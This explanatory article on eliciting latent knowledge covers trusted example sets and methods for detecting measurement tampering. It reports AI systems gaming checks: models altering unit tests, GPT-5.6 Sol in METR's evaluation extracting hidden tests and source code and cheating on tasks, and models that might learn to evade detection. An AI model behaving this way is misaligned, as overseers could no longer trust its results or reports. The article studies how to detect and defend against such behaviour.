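# Trusted example sets for eliciting what an AI system knows: selection, use and coverage

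## The problem and the trusted-set assumption

A trusted set is a collection of examples that researchers assume have correct labels and untampered measurements. Researchers use these sets to study eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the report. A system that runs a power plant or writes software may learn facts that its overseers cannot observe, including that the readings they rely on are wrong. Several methods for eliciting such facts start from cases that people understand and try to generalize to cases they do not.

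### The diamond in the vault

ELK got its name and its standard illustration from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and has many sensors and actuators for stopping thieves. The actuators are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI operates them for the owner. The core of the AI is a predictor, a model that takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. People judge which predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure looks through many action sequences for one whose predicted video scores well.

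The video can look good even when the diamond has been stolen. Some action sequences keep the thief out, but others let the thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake on the pedestal, or interfere with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The search treats all of these alike because it scores only the video.

The predictor's computation must differ depending on whether the diamond is really there or a robber has tampered with the camera so that it still shows one. To correctly predict what the tampered camera will show, the model must take the tampering into account. Information that the model uses but that does not appear in the video is called "latent knowledge". Christiano and colleagues keep to questions with plain factual answers, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, so that nobody has to decide first whether an AI can "lie".

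Adding cameras helps, but *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues against relying on it. The paper argues that a capable enough system might find plans that defeat any number of sensors, and that continually installing sensors to protect the diamond from one's own AI is an unstable arrangement. It proposes questioning the predictor instead, through a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers in words. Nobody can supply reliable answers for the hard cases, so researchers would train the reporter on easy ones, such as scenarios in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can follow everything it does, in the hope that it will keep answering correctly when the cases get hard.

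That hope is fairly reasonable, because the predictor already has to work out what is going on, and translating the result into words may be the simplest way to answer questions about it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls a reporter that does this a direct translator. But another reporter, the human simulator, would get the same training answers right by working out what a person would conclude from the video and actions alone. On easy cases the person is right, so the two reporters give identical answers and training can't distinguish between them. On a hard case, where the tampering is too clever for a person to spot, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

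### The worst case

ARC evaluates proposals by having a "builder" propose a training strategy and a "breaker" describe a possible situation in which it fails. One coherent failure is enough to reject the proposal, even if the situation seems unlikely. The failure must be clear-cut, meaning that the model understands the question and has the information to know better, but still gives a plainly wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for working this way. First, a strategy that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could stop working soon after the systems reach human level, perhaps with little warning. Second, working through simplified cases on paper is quicker than waiting for experiments.

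By this standard, better data does not fix the reporter. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then supplies the labels. The operator knows what the trick was, so a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer now gets some answers wrong. But a reporter that imitates a very thorough observer, one who checks for every trick a human might think of, gets them right. It still fails when the AI uses an attack that relies on physics no human knows. Giving the operator AI assistants to improve human understanding does not solve the problem, since the bad reporter can imitate the best-informed human that the training budget can produce. The ARC report concludes that something besides data must favour the direct translator.

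Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned a version of this argument into a theorem. They represent the world as a causal diagram in which the developers can observe some variables and not others, and the reward used in training may depend only on the variables they can observe. They define an honest answer as the agent's own best guess. If the question concerns a variable Y, then the answer y is honest when

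Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes) for every possible value ŷ,

where the probabilities are the agent's own. Honesty therefore differs from truthfulness, since an agent can honestly report a mistaken belief. An "evaluation simulator" gives the best guess of whoever marks the answers, which is the human simulator again, with the human replaced by any marking process.

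If the marker makes no mistakes in training but would make some in at least one situation outside it, training may still produce the evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove this for a training strategy that does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training. In their example, an agent learns to classify code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the agent may learn either which code is correct or which code the engineer would call correct, and these differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the marker makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern an agent can learn, every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

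The theorem establishes a possibility without estimating how likely it is. It also covers only strategies that judge an agent solely by its behaviour. It therefore doesn't rule out a method that reads the model's internal computation, or has some other reason to prefer one of two agents that behave alike, though such a method might still fail.

### Granting a clean set

The usual relaxation takes a clean set of examples as given. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 follow-up from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), assumes a dataset of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault, and in every one of them it appears to stay because it did stay. The question then narrows to whether, in a new case where the diamond appears safe, it appears so for the same reason as in the clean cases. ARC still wanted a method that would hold in the worst case. Roger, Greenblatt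 and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, had the weaker goal of finding methods that work on average, on existing language models and on questions about concrete outcomes.

Episodes from an early stage of training can serve as the trusted set for judging a later stage. Roger and colleagues consider an AI that first learns to imitate human demonstrations and then improves by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and is rewarded for good measurements. During the imitation stage, people understand what the system does and can rule out tampering, but they may no longer understand it after the reinforcement learning.

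A reporter trained on easy questions with perfect labels can still turn out to be a human simulator. Anyone who proposes to use trusted examples must therefore explain what else will favor a truthful reporter over a human simulator, such as a second source of data, access to the model's internals, or a reason to expect that the truthful reporter is easier to learn.

### Terms

A measurement is an observable check on whether the wanted outcome occurred, such as a camera image of the pedestal. In software, the usual measurement is a unit test, a small program that runs a piece of code and compares its result with the expected one. Measurement tampering means making the measurements show the wanted outcome when it did not occur, as when a coding model alters the unit tests so that they pass.

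Let y be 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, and let m₁, …, mₖ be the measurements, each 1 if it looks good and 0 if it looks bad. In the trusted set, every measurement equals y. For example, this set could be the records of nights when a guard sat in the vault and watched the diamond. The untrusted set is a wider collection in which measurements or labels may be wrong, and nobody knows which ones. It could be the records of all the nights since the guard left and the AI took over.

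Roger and colleagues call an example a real positive if all its measurements are good and the outcome occurred, as when every camera shows the diamond and the diamond is there. An example is a fake positive if all its measurements are good but the outcome did not occur, as when every camera shows the diamond but it is in a robber's bag. Roger and colleagues avoid the more familiar "true positive" and "false positive" because those terms describe whether a classifier's prediction was right, whereas whether an example is a real or fake positive does not depend on any classifier's prediction.

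A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and output. If h is the list of activations for one night at the vault, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to a constant b, giving w·h + b. It classifies the diamond as safe when this total is above zero. The weights w define a direction in activation space. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes ELK as the search for patterns in the activations that robustly track the true state of the world, even when nobody can trust the model's output.

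The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two classes. It is the probability that a random example of one class scores above a random example of the other. For tampering, the classes that matter are real and fake positives:

AUROC = Pr(score of a random real positive > score of a random fake positive), with ties counting one half.

Suppose a detector gives three real positives the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two fake positives the scores 0.7 and 0.2. The real positive scores higher in five of the six real-fake pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1, and 0.5 is chance. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector separates the classes to some extent but ranks them the wrong way round. The AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it can be calculated before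 anyone decides how high a score must be to act on it.

### Two classifiers that agree on every trusted example

The variable a represents the statement "all measurements are good": it is 1 when every measurement m is 1, and 0 otherwise. In the trusted set, each measurement equals the truth y, so a also equals y. One classifier could learn y and another could learn a, with both used to predict whether the diamond is safe.

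| Example | In the trusted set? | Truth (y) | All measurements good (a) | Classifier that learned the truth | Classifier that learned the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, all cameras show it (real positive) | Yes | 1 | 1 | Safe | Safe |
| Diamond gone, all cameras show it gone | Yes | 0 | 0 | Gone | Gone |
| Diamond gone, some cameras fooled | No | 0 | 0 | Gone | Gone |
| Diamond gone, all cameras fooled (fake positive) | No | 0 | 1 | Gone | Safe |

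Both classifiers score perfectly on the trusted set. Training works by reducing the gap between a classifier's output and the label, and since the label is the same number whether one calls it y or a, the gap is zero for both. Ten times as many trusted examples of the same kind would leave the tie exactly where it was. Outside the trusted set the classifiers part company on fake positives. (They could also differ where the outcome occurred and a measurement wrongly looks bad, but Roger and colleagues set up the problem so that this almost never happens.)

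In practice, training may favor the measurements over the truth. The methods that Roger and colleagues study start from a model that has learned to predict the measurements, so its activations are certain to contain a direction for "all measurements are good" but may not contain one for the truth. Roger and colleagues expect training on the trusted set alone to work when the trusted and untrusted examples are not too different and the truth is easier to compute than the combined measurements. The vault might well meet the second condition if the model represents "the diamond is there" as one simple fact and derives the view from each camera from it.

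Roger and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that the obvious fix, adding correctly labelled fake positives to the trusted set, is impossible. First, somebody would have to learn the truth about those examples from a further measurement, such as a person's judgement on looking at the data, and they want methods that still work when the AI can fool that measurement too. Second, it may be too hard to construct an example in which every measurement is fooled while still understanding the situation well enough to know the truth. Both reasons have less force against examples in which only some of the measurements are fooled, and Roger and colleagues admit that they left those out of the trusted set mostly for simplicity.

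### What a clean set is still good for

A clean set offers several things that are hard to get otherwise, even if it can't break the tie between a classifier that tracks the truth and one that reproduces the labellers' mistakes. The most obvious is correct labels. When label quality is unknown, the classifier that reproduces the mistakes can fit the labels better, so training favours it. If the labels are correct, the two classifiers fit equally well, and extra evidence, or luck about which is easier to learn, can lead training to the truthful one.

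The labels also show which end of a learned direction means "true". A method that uses no labels might find a direction in the activations that separates the cases into two clusters, but the clusters do not show which one holds the safe diamonds. Choosing the wrong cluster turns a good detector into one that is reliably wrong. A handful of labelled examples fixes the orientation, at least for cases like those examples, but it can flip on other cases. On one of their benchmark datasets, Roger and colleagues got AUROCs significantly below 0.5 from probes that they had fitted on trusted examples.

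The trusted set also provides a record of normal processing. If the diamond actually stayed in place in every clean case, the activations in those cases show what the model's computation looks like when nothing is wrong, and we can check whether the computation in any new case looks the same. This use, known as anomaly detection, needs no examples of tampering.

A clean set can be used to set alarm thresholds. Suppose a detector gives each episode a suspicion score, and the owner of the vault has 1,000 clean episodes that played no part in building the detector. If she sets the threshold so that ten of them trigger the alarm, she can expect roughly one false alarm per hundred further clean episodes of the same kind. She can't estimate how many fake positives the alarm will catch, because she has none to count. The false-alarm rate also may not hold for clean episodes of a different kind.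 The Alignment Research Center describes a vault whose training data contain no attempted robberies. If a thief then comes and the AI stops him with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred in the data, and the detector may flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering.

### How the assumption can break

All of these uses depend on the set being what its makers believe it is and being relevant to the cases at hand. The set can fail to meet these conditions in four ways.

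- There may be too few examples, so that a classifier fits accidents of the particular cases in the set and a threshold rests on a handful of scores.
- Contamination, the presence of tampered or mislabelled examples in a set believed to be clean, can make tampering pass for normal and, where the labelling errors follow a pattern, reward a classifier for learning the pattern.
- Coverage may be poor, meaning that the set lacks kinds of example the method will meet in use, as the vault data lacked robberies.
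- A later distribution shift can make a set that was clean and representative on the day it was collected a poor guide to present cases, as when the wind gauge at a weather station, in an example from Friedl and colleagues, jams and from then on always shows "no wind".

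## Choosing examples that can be trusted

Anyone building a trusted set needs a reason to believe that its labels are correct and that its measurements have not been tampered with. The reason may be that people understand exactly what happened in each example, that the system had no incentive to tamper at the time, or that someone paid for a better check. Each reason applies only to some kinds of example, so the reason for trusting a set largely determines which kinds the set lacks.

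### Actions that people understand

The most direct approach is to use only actions whose effects people can follow. Roger and colleagues did this in a benchmark where a short Python program represents the vault as a list that starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" takes one to four actions and a "robber" takes three to five. Three measurements then check whether something in the vault shines like a diamond, whether something is as hard as one, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond".

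The researchers hand-wrote 29 easy and 76 hard templates for the actions. Programs made only from easy templates never produce a good measurement when the diamond is gone. Hard templates make that possible, for instance by swapping the vault for a fake with similar properties. The trusted set has 5,000 programs that use only easy templates, and the untrusted set has 20,000 that use both kinds.

Researchers can trust the examples here by understanding 29 templates instead of inspecting 5,000 programs, so further examples take almost no extra work. But someone also has to know how the actions combine. In one fake positive, the protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond into the vault. The rock does no harm by itself, but if the robber then takes the diamond, the hardness reading still looks right. Researchers can check a toy program by running the code and looking for the diamond, but the owner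 of a real vault would have to reason through the combinations.

This approach excludes tampering, but also legitimate actions that are hard to follow, which are often the reason for using an AI. A clean set for a power plant might contain many records of someone opening a single valve and none of the complicated sequences that the owner wanted an AI for.

Roger and colleagues built three more datasets with the same split between simple and complicated cases:

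- In the stories dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to make a certain profit by a deadline. GPT-4 also predicted what an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and by going through the transactions. The trusted stories use very simple English and draw on fewer plot elements.
- The text dataset pairs a passage with a list of conditional edits, such as "if the text is technical, add ranting". The question is whether the last condition on the list holds. If it does, the edited passage will contain joy, confident predictions and a reference to a film, and the measurements check for these. Other edits can produce look-alikes, and the trusted set contains none of those.
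- The functions dataset asks whether a piece of code does what its description requires, and the measurements are the results of five to ten unit tests. The trusted functions have at most four lines.

| Dataset | Rule for the trusted set | Trusted share of training examples | Found only in the untrusted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Only the 29 easy action templates | 5,000 of 25,000 (20%) | Actions from the 76 hard templates |
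| Stories | Very simple English, fewer plot elements | 11% of 3,825 | Hacking or forgery to make money, outsiders who interfere, tampering by the AI |
| Text properties | A restricted set of conditions, no look-alike edits | 25% of 5,313 | Look-alike edits, other conditions |
| Functions | At most four lines, minus wrong functions that passed some tests | 10% of 113,560 | Longer functions, wrong functions that pass some or all tests |

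The functions dataset needed a second rule because short code can be wrong and still pass its tests. Roger and colleagues give the example of a two-line function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first one. It passes if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. They therefore used their reference solution for each problem to find and remove every function of up to four lines that was wrong but passed at least one test. Someone without reference solutions would have to read every short function, and would then trust the examples because they had been read, not because they were short. The removal also means that every wrong function left in the trusted set fails all its tests, so a classifier trained on that set has no examples of subtle bugs labelled as bugs.

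Even these labels are imperfect. About four-fifths of the data came from AI-generated problems, for which the ground truth was GPT-4's own solution. Roger and colleagues put the error rate of those solutions below 5%.

They also tried a simpler rule in an easier version of the stories dataset. A story counted as trusted if it contained none of fourteen words, including "hack", "bank", "auditor" and "fake". The rule is easy to apply to any number of stories, but it only works if the writer has no reason to avoid the words. An AI trying to make its plan look innocent could describe a forged website without using any of them.

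### Episodes from before reward optimization

A developer who trains a system first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning can get a trusted set with little extra work by keeping the imitation episodes and their measurements. These episodes can be trusted because training does not yet reward the system for good measurements. They are probably the most natural source of trusted examples for an AI company.

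However, a system that imitates people can also imitate their shortcuts, so demonstrations from programmers who sometimes rig a test would contaminate the set. The early episodes also leave out whatever the system learned to do later, and the developer uses reinforcement learning because it teaches new behaviour. Roger and colleagues use this case to motivate their work, but their experiments provide little evidence about how much these problems matter, because they wrote the tampering into fixed datasets instead of training a system until it tampered.

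### Paying for a better check

Another option is to verify some cases with a measurement that is too expensive for everyday use, such as having the guard sit in the vault all night. This lets the set include hard cases. The owner could pick nights at random, including nights when the AI did something complicated, and get a set that resembles ordinary operation far more closely than a set of simple actions would.

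Cost limits the size of such a set, and not every outcome can be checked this way. Roger and colleagues expect that overseers could usually track only concrete outcomes that are clear to people and appear quickly, perhaps within a week. Whether a power plant generated electricity or merely bought and resold it is a good candidate for such a check, but whether a research idea will eventually prove useful is not.

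Paying more for a check does not guarantee a correct answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that even people who have a PhD or are studying for one can get up to 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong, although the problems have objective answers. If the AI can fool the expensive check too, the set will contain false positives that are labelled as trusted.

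### Environments that rule out tampering

Developers can also try to make tampering impossible, for example by running the unit tests on a machine that the model cannot reach. They can then trust the episodes because of the design, without inspecting each one, and most of the work is engineering. However, such a set contains no episodes in which the system could have tampered but did the job properly, and a detector will have to recognise those episodes as clean.

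The design may also have flaws that the model can exploit. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks that kept some information hidden from the model. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. To call an environment tamper-proof is to predict what the model can do, and developers should test that prediction by trying to break in.

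### Easy for whom?

For question answering, researchers usually build the trusted set from easy questions, because people can label those reliably and cheaply. Mallen and colleagues call the easiest 25% of questions in each dataset easy and the hardest 25% hard. These cutoffs don't specify how to rank the questions by difficulty.

Hase and colleagues want "hard" to mean that people struggle to label the question correctly, and they use several stand-ins for this. Some reflect human effort, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. School science questions count as easy at grades 3 to 5 and hard at grade 8, while arithmetic word problems count as easy with two or three steps and hard with six to eleven. Other measures use the length of the question or answer, with the shortest 30% counting as easy. They also score questions by the probability that models assign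 to the correct answer after training on increasing amounts of data.

Mallen and colleagues chose a measure to suit each of their twelve datasets:

- For facts about cities they used the city's population, and for authorship of books the number of reader ratings, on the theory that models know more about famous things.
- For arithmetic they used the size of the smaller number, or of the only number when the task was squaring.
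- For science questions, the sentiment of Amazon product reviews and logical implication, they used the average loss of a family of language models called Pythia, which is low when those models give the correct answer a high probability.

These rankings often disagree. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. They used a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

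Pr(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. Fitting the formula to all the models' answers gives an estimate of each question's difficulty and each model's ability.

Kordi and colleagues then compared this ranking with the human ones, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on a benchmark of competition mathematics. The correlation for the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on grade-school word problems but −0.08 on the competition problems. On a broad exam benchmark, longer answers went with slightly easier questions (−0.28). School grade hardly predicted how difficult questions were for models.

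Each measure lets in a different kind of bad example. Human effort is the best guide to whether the labels are right, but selecting by it lets in questions that a child can answer and the model can't. Their labels are correct, but the model may have no latent knowledge of the answers, so they are poor material for a probe. Selecting by length lets in anything short and subtle, like the two-line function that doubles a number.

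Model accuracy measures agreement with the recorded label, even if the label is wrong. If the label is a common misconception, a model that learned from human writing may well agree with it, and the question will be ranked as easy. Measuring accuracy also requires a recorded answer for every question in the ranking, including the hard ones. Mallen and colleagues accept this requirement in a benchmark, where they have all the answers. Someone building a trusted set for real use could rank by the model's confidence instead, but Kordi and colleagues warn that models are often wrong about their own abilities.

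It therefore seems sensible to choose examples by how difficult they are for humans, and then to check what the set contains by measuring how difficult the examples are for the model.

### Easy sets are unrepresentative by construction

One dataset from Mallen and colleagues consists of questions about whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, ranked from easiest to hardest by the city's population. The trusted set is the easiest quarter, which contains only the biggest cities, so the correct answer is always yes. A classifier that answers yes to everything gets a perfect score on it.

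Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) reused most of these datasets in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Their trusted set contained questions below the 25th percentile of difficulty, and their test set contained questions above the 75th. On the population questions, "true" was the correct answer for 100% of the trusted set and 0% of the test set. On the science questions, the share fell from over 99% to under 1%, a shift that Johnston and colleagues call extreme and unintended. A likely cause is that the Pythia models are biased towards "yes", which makes every question with the answer "yes" look easy. Many of the other datasets had small to medium shifts.

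A builder can repair this fault by selecting the easiest examples separately for each answer, or by choosing a better measure of difficulty. A village of 500 people is arguably an easy "no", but the population ranking puts it among the hardest questions. Balancing the answers does not remove the other differences between easy and hard cases, and neither does enlarging the set. If the rule is "at most four lines", a larger set will just contain more functions of at most four lines.

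A little arithmetic shows how much this leaves open. Let p be the share of all cases that pass the selection rule. Then

overall error rate = p × (error rate on cases that pass) + (1 − p) × (error rate on the rest).

The trusted set lets researchers estimate a classifier's error rate on easy cases, but not on the rest. If easy cases make up a tenth of all cases, a classifier that makes no errors on them could have an overall error rate anywhere from 0 to 90%. Researchers need evidence from outside the trusted set to narrow that range.

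### Should the set include known tampering?

Roger and colleagues kept tampered examples out of the trusted set because they doubted that people could build and label them reliably. For practical use, however, they propose deliberately creating examples of tampering. They worry that a system trained to get good measurements will produce many episodes in which all the measurements look good, whether because the outcome was good or because of tampering, and very few with the conflicting measurements that some detection methods learn from.

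They suggest two ways to get examples of tampering. People could tamper with some of the measurements themselves, for example by sticking a photograph over one camera and leaving the other alone. This is likely to be feasible even if fooling every camera is not. Developers could also fine-tune a copy of the system with an objective that encourages tampering, perhaps by penalising inconsistent measurements less, and run it in an environment where tampering does little damage.

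Human-made tampering gives reliable labels, because whoever stuck up the photograph and took the diamond knows that the diamond is gone. But partial tampering cannot separate a classifier that learned the truth from one that learned "all measurements are good", because both answer "gone" when one camera still shows an empty pedestal. Partial tampering can help only if it leaves traces that complete tampering also leaves. Human-made examples will also leave out tricks that people can't think of, which were the Alignment Research Center's original worry. The fine-tuned copy might find stranger tricks, but then nobody can be sure which of its consistent-looking episodes are real.

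Examples of deliberate tampering still seem worth having, as long as the builder stores them separately. Mixing them with the clean episodes would spoil the record of normal behaviour and distort any alarm threshold based on it.

### Sorting clean runs from cheating ones

Developers often want to pick out the clean runs from a set that has already finished. METR faced this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

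The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model cheats in six of ten attempts at long tasks. In the other four, it succeeds once and fails three times. Its success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 25% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs.

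Someone building a trusted set would naturally discard suspect runs, but doing so left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR had few long tasks to begin with. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. The remaining runs may all be clean, but they provide little evidence about long tasks, where the estimate most needed it. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

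The rules also need to define what counts as clean. A model might read the hidden tests and then write a correct solution anyway. Roger and colleagues had a similar problem in the vault. In half of the programs they generated, the diamond was safe and every measurement looked good, but at least one measurement would have looked good even with the diamond gone. Such cases are labelled correctly, so they could help teach a classifier where the diamond is, but they would be poor examples of normal behaviour.

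Finally, "clean" in a set sorted this way means that nobody detected any cheating. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, and it credits OpenAI with extensive monitoring of internal use and with not training the model to make its reasoning look better. These practices help people find misbehaviour, but runs in which they find none may still contain some. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because the models might have learned to evade detection. A drop in flagged runs after further training is therefore not enough for a developer to conclude that the unflagged runs have become safer to trust.

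## Training a tampering detector on trusted and untrusted episodes

A developer with a trusted set usually also has a far larger collection of episodes that nobody has checked. The unchecked episodes have no true labels, but they have measurements, which carry information even when some are fake. Roger and colleagues compared seven ways of training a detector with these two collections. They used their four datasets: programs that guard or steal a diamond, stories about an AI with a profit target, passages edited according to a list of conditions, and functions with unit tests.

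The detector has to give real positives higher scores than fake positives. During training, the developer knows each example's text, its measurements and which set it came from, but not whether the outcome really occurred in the untrusted examples. Roger and colleagues held back the true labels and used them at the end to calculate the AUROC. They also used them to choose which techniques to include in the main paper, so the published results may be slightly better than a developer without true labels should expect.

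The AUROC here ignores examples with an unfavourable measurement, such as code that fails a test. Rejecting a correct function that fails its tests does little harm, and it gives the coding model a reason to write code that also looks correct. But accepting a broken function that passes its tests puts a bug into the codebase.

### Predicting the measurements first

Most of the techniques start from a language model trained to predict the measurements. The text of each example ends with placeholders for the measurement results. A probe at each placeholder reads the model's activations and outputs the probability that the corresponding measurement is good. Another probe, at the last position, outputs the probability that all of them are good. The probes and the model are trained together. Roger and colleagues call the result the pure prediction model. For each dataset, they used the smallest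 language model that predicted well enough.

| Dataset | Language model | AUROC for predicting measurements on untrusted examples | Real positives for each fake positive in the untrusted training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Codegen, 350 million parameters | 0.93 to 0.97 | 4 |
| Stories | Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.91 to 0.92 | about 1.2 |
| Text properties | MPT, 7 billion | 0.75 to 0.84 | 10 |
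| Functions | Codegen, 2 billion | 0.77 to 0.80 | 8 |

Researchers hope that a model has to infer whether an outcome occurred in order to predict several measurements of it. If the model does infer this, the answer should be somewhere in its activations, and a probe might find it. Roger and colleagues tried to build datasets that require this inference, but they know of no simple test to confirm that they succeeded.

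Simply asking a language model whether the diamond is there would work on some of these datasets, and GPT-4 supplied the true labels for the stories this way. Roger and colleagues expect this approach to fail in the cases that matter most, where the model can extract more from the data than people can. Human writing doesn't pair such cases with correct answers, so a model trained on it would probably give the answer a person would believe.

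### What each technique trains on

All seven techniques minimise a loss called the binary cross-entropy. If the detector outputs probability p and the label is t, then

BCE(p, t) = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p).

When the label is 1, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The techniques differ in which examples they include and which label they attach. In the table, 1 means training pushes the detector's score up, 0 means training pushes it down, and a dash means the technique leaves the examples out.

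| Technique | Trusted, all good | Trusted, all bad | Untrusted, all good | Untrusted, mixed | Untrusted, all bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the trusted set | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on all measurements | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New probe on trusted data | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Probing for evidence of tampering | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| Dirtiness probing | 1 | – | 0 | – | – |
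| Probing after concept erasure | 1 | 0 | Only to find the direction to erase | Only to find the direction to erase | Only to find the direction to erase |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The "untrusted, all good" column is the important one because it mixes real positives with fake ones. Fine-tuning on all measurements labels both as good, dirtiness probing labels both as suspect, and most of the other techniques leave both unlabeled.

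### Taking the labels as they are

Let T be the trusted set, U the untrusted set, and a the label that is 1 when all measurements are good. Let p₀ be the detector's output for "all good" and pᵢ its output for measurement i. The simplest technique takes a pretrained model, attaches a probe, and adjusts everything to minimise

average over T of BCE(p₀, a).

This approach trains a detector on the true labels of trusted episodes in the hope that it generalizes to untrusted ones, which is more likely if the two sets are similar and the truth is easier to compute than the alternatives. Security researchers similarly fine-tune models on clean data to counter backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model. Roger and colleagues found, to their surprise, that training on trusted examples worked slightly better if the model had first learned to predict the measurements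 on all the data.

Fine-tuning on all measurements is how one gets the pure prediction model in the first place, and its "all good" output can also serve as a detector. The loss is

average over T and U of [BCE(p₀, a) + Σᵢ BCE(pᵢ, mᵢ)].

Real and fake positives have identical labels here, so the model's output can separate them only if the model is less confident on the fake ones, perhaps because it can't reliably predict whether the tampering will succeed. This is a strange thing to rely on, because a model that predicted every measurement perfectly would give every positive example a score of 1, and its AUROC as a tampering detector would be 0.5.

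Another option is to freeze the pure prediction model and fit a new probe to its activations, using only trusted examples and the same loss as for fine-tuning on the trusted set. This works if the activations contain a direction for the truth and the new probe learns it. But the direction for "all measurements are good" fits the trusted labels equally well, so the new probe may learn roughly the same direction as the old one.

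### Looking for traces of tampering

Roger and colleagues put most hope in a technique that learns from failed tampering. If an AI hacks one camera and misses the other, the footage conflicts, and an honest failure would rarely look like that. The technique gathers the untrusted examples in which some measurements are good and others bad, and fits a probe to distinguish them from the trusted set. Writing Uⁱ for these inconsistent examples, Roger and colleagues minimise

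average over T and Uⁱ of BCE(p, z),

where z is 1 if the measurements agree with each other and 0 if they don't. Trusted examples get the label 1 whether the diamond is safe or stolen, because neither case involves tampering. The probe therefore learns about tampering without learning where the diamond is. The assumption is that partial tampering leaves traces in the activations that successful tampering leaves too.

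One program from the diamond dataset shows how tampering detection differs from ordinary measurement prediction. The vault is a list containing a diamond. The protector replaces the shine reading with a function that always returns the right value for a diamond, puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list, and changes the printed contents to always include the word "Diamond". The robber then removes the diamond, which is the last item in the list. All three measurements look good even though the diamond is gone, so this is a fake positive.

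Fine-tuning on all measurements gives this program the label 1. Suppose the model outputs 0.6 for the tampered vault, because it assigns some probability to one of the tricks failing, and 0.95 for an ordinary safe vault. The loss on the tampered vault is −log 0.6, or 0.51, and training reduces it by pushing the output towards 1. Further training therefore removes the difference in outputs, which was all that distinguished the two vaults.

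Probing for evidence leaves the program out of training because its measurements agree, but the training data can include similar programs with just one of the tricks. If the protector only adds the rock, then when the diamond is gone, the hardness reading looks right and the other two look wrong, so the program gets the label 0. Suppose for illustration that the activations contain one number for each trick, which is 1 if the trick hides a missing diamond. Suppose also that the probe has learned a weight of −3 for each number and a constant of 2. A vault without tricks then scores 2, a vault with one trick scores −1, and the vault with all three scores −7. The probe ranks this fake positive as the most suspicious, although it never trained on a vault with all three tricks.

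Adding untrusted examples in which every measurement is bad, with the label "no tampering", worked about as well as leaving them out on the diamond programs but worse on the stories. Adding untrusted positives with that label didn't work, since some of them are fake positives, which the probe is supposed to catch. Fine-tuning the whole model instead of fitting a probe made results worse on the diamond and text datasets.

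The technique also has trouble with third parties. Suppose a thief tries to hack the cameras and the AI stops him. The diamond is safe, but signs of tampering could easily have appeared, much as in a successful theft. Roger and colleagues don't know how to distinguish a thwarted theft from a successful one with this approach. If a developer penalised both, the AI would have a reason not to defend the cameras.

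### Asking which examples look least familiar

Dirtiness probing needs no inconsistent measurements. It takes only examples with all measurements good and trains a probe to predict whether each one comes from the trusted set:

average over T⁺ and U⁺ of BCE(p, t), where t is 1 for trusted examples and 0 for untrusted ones.

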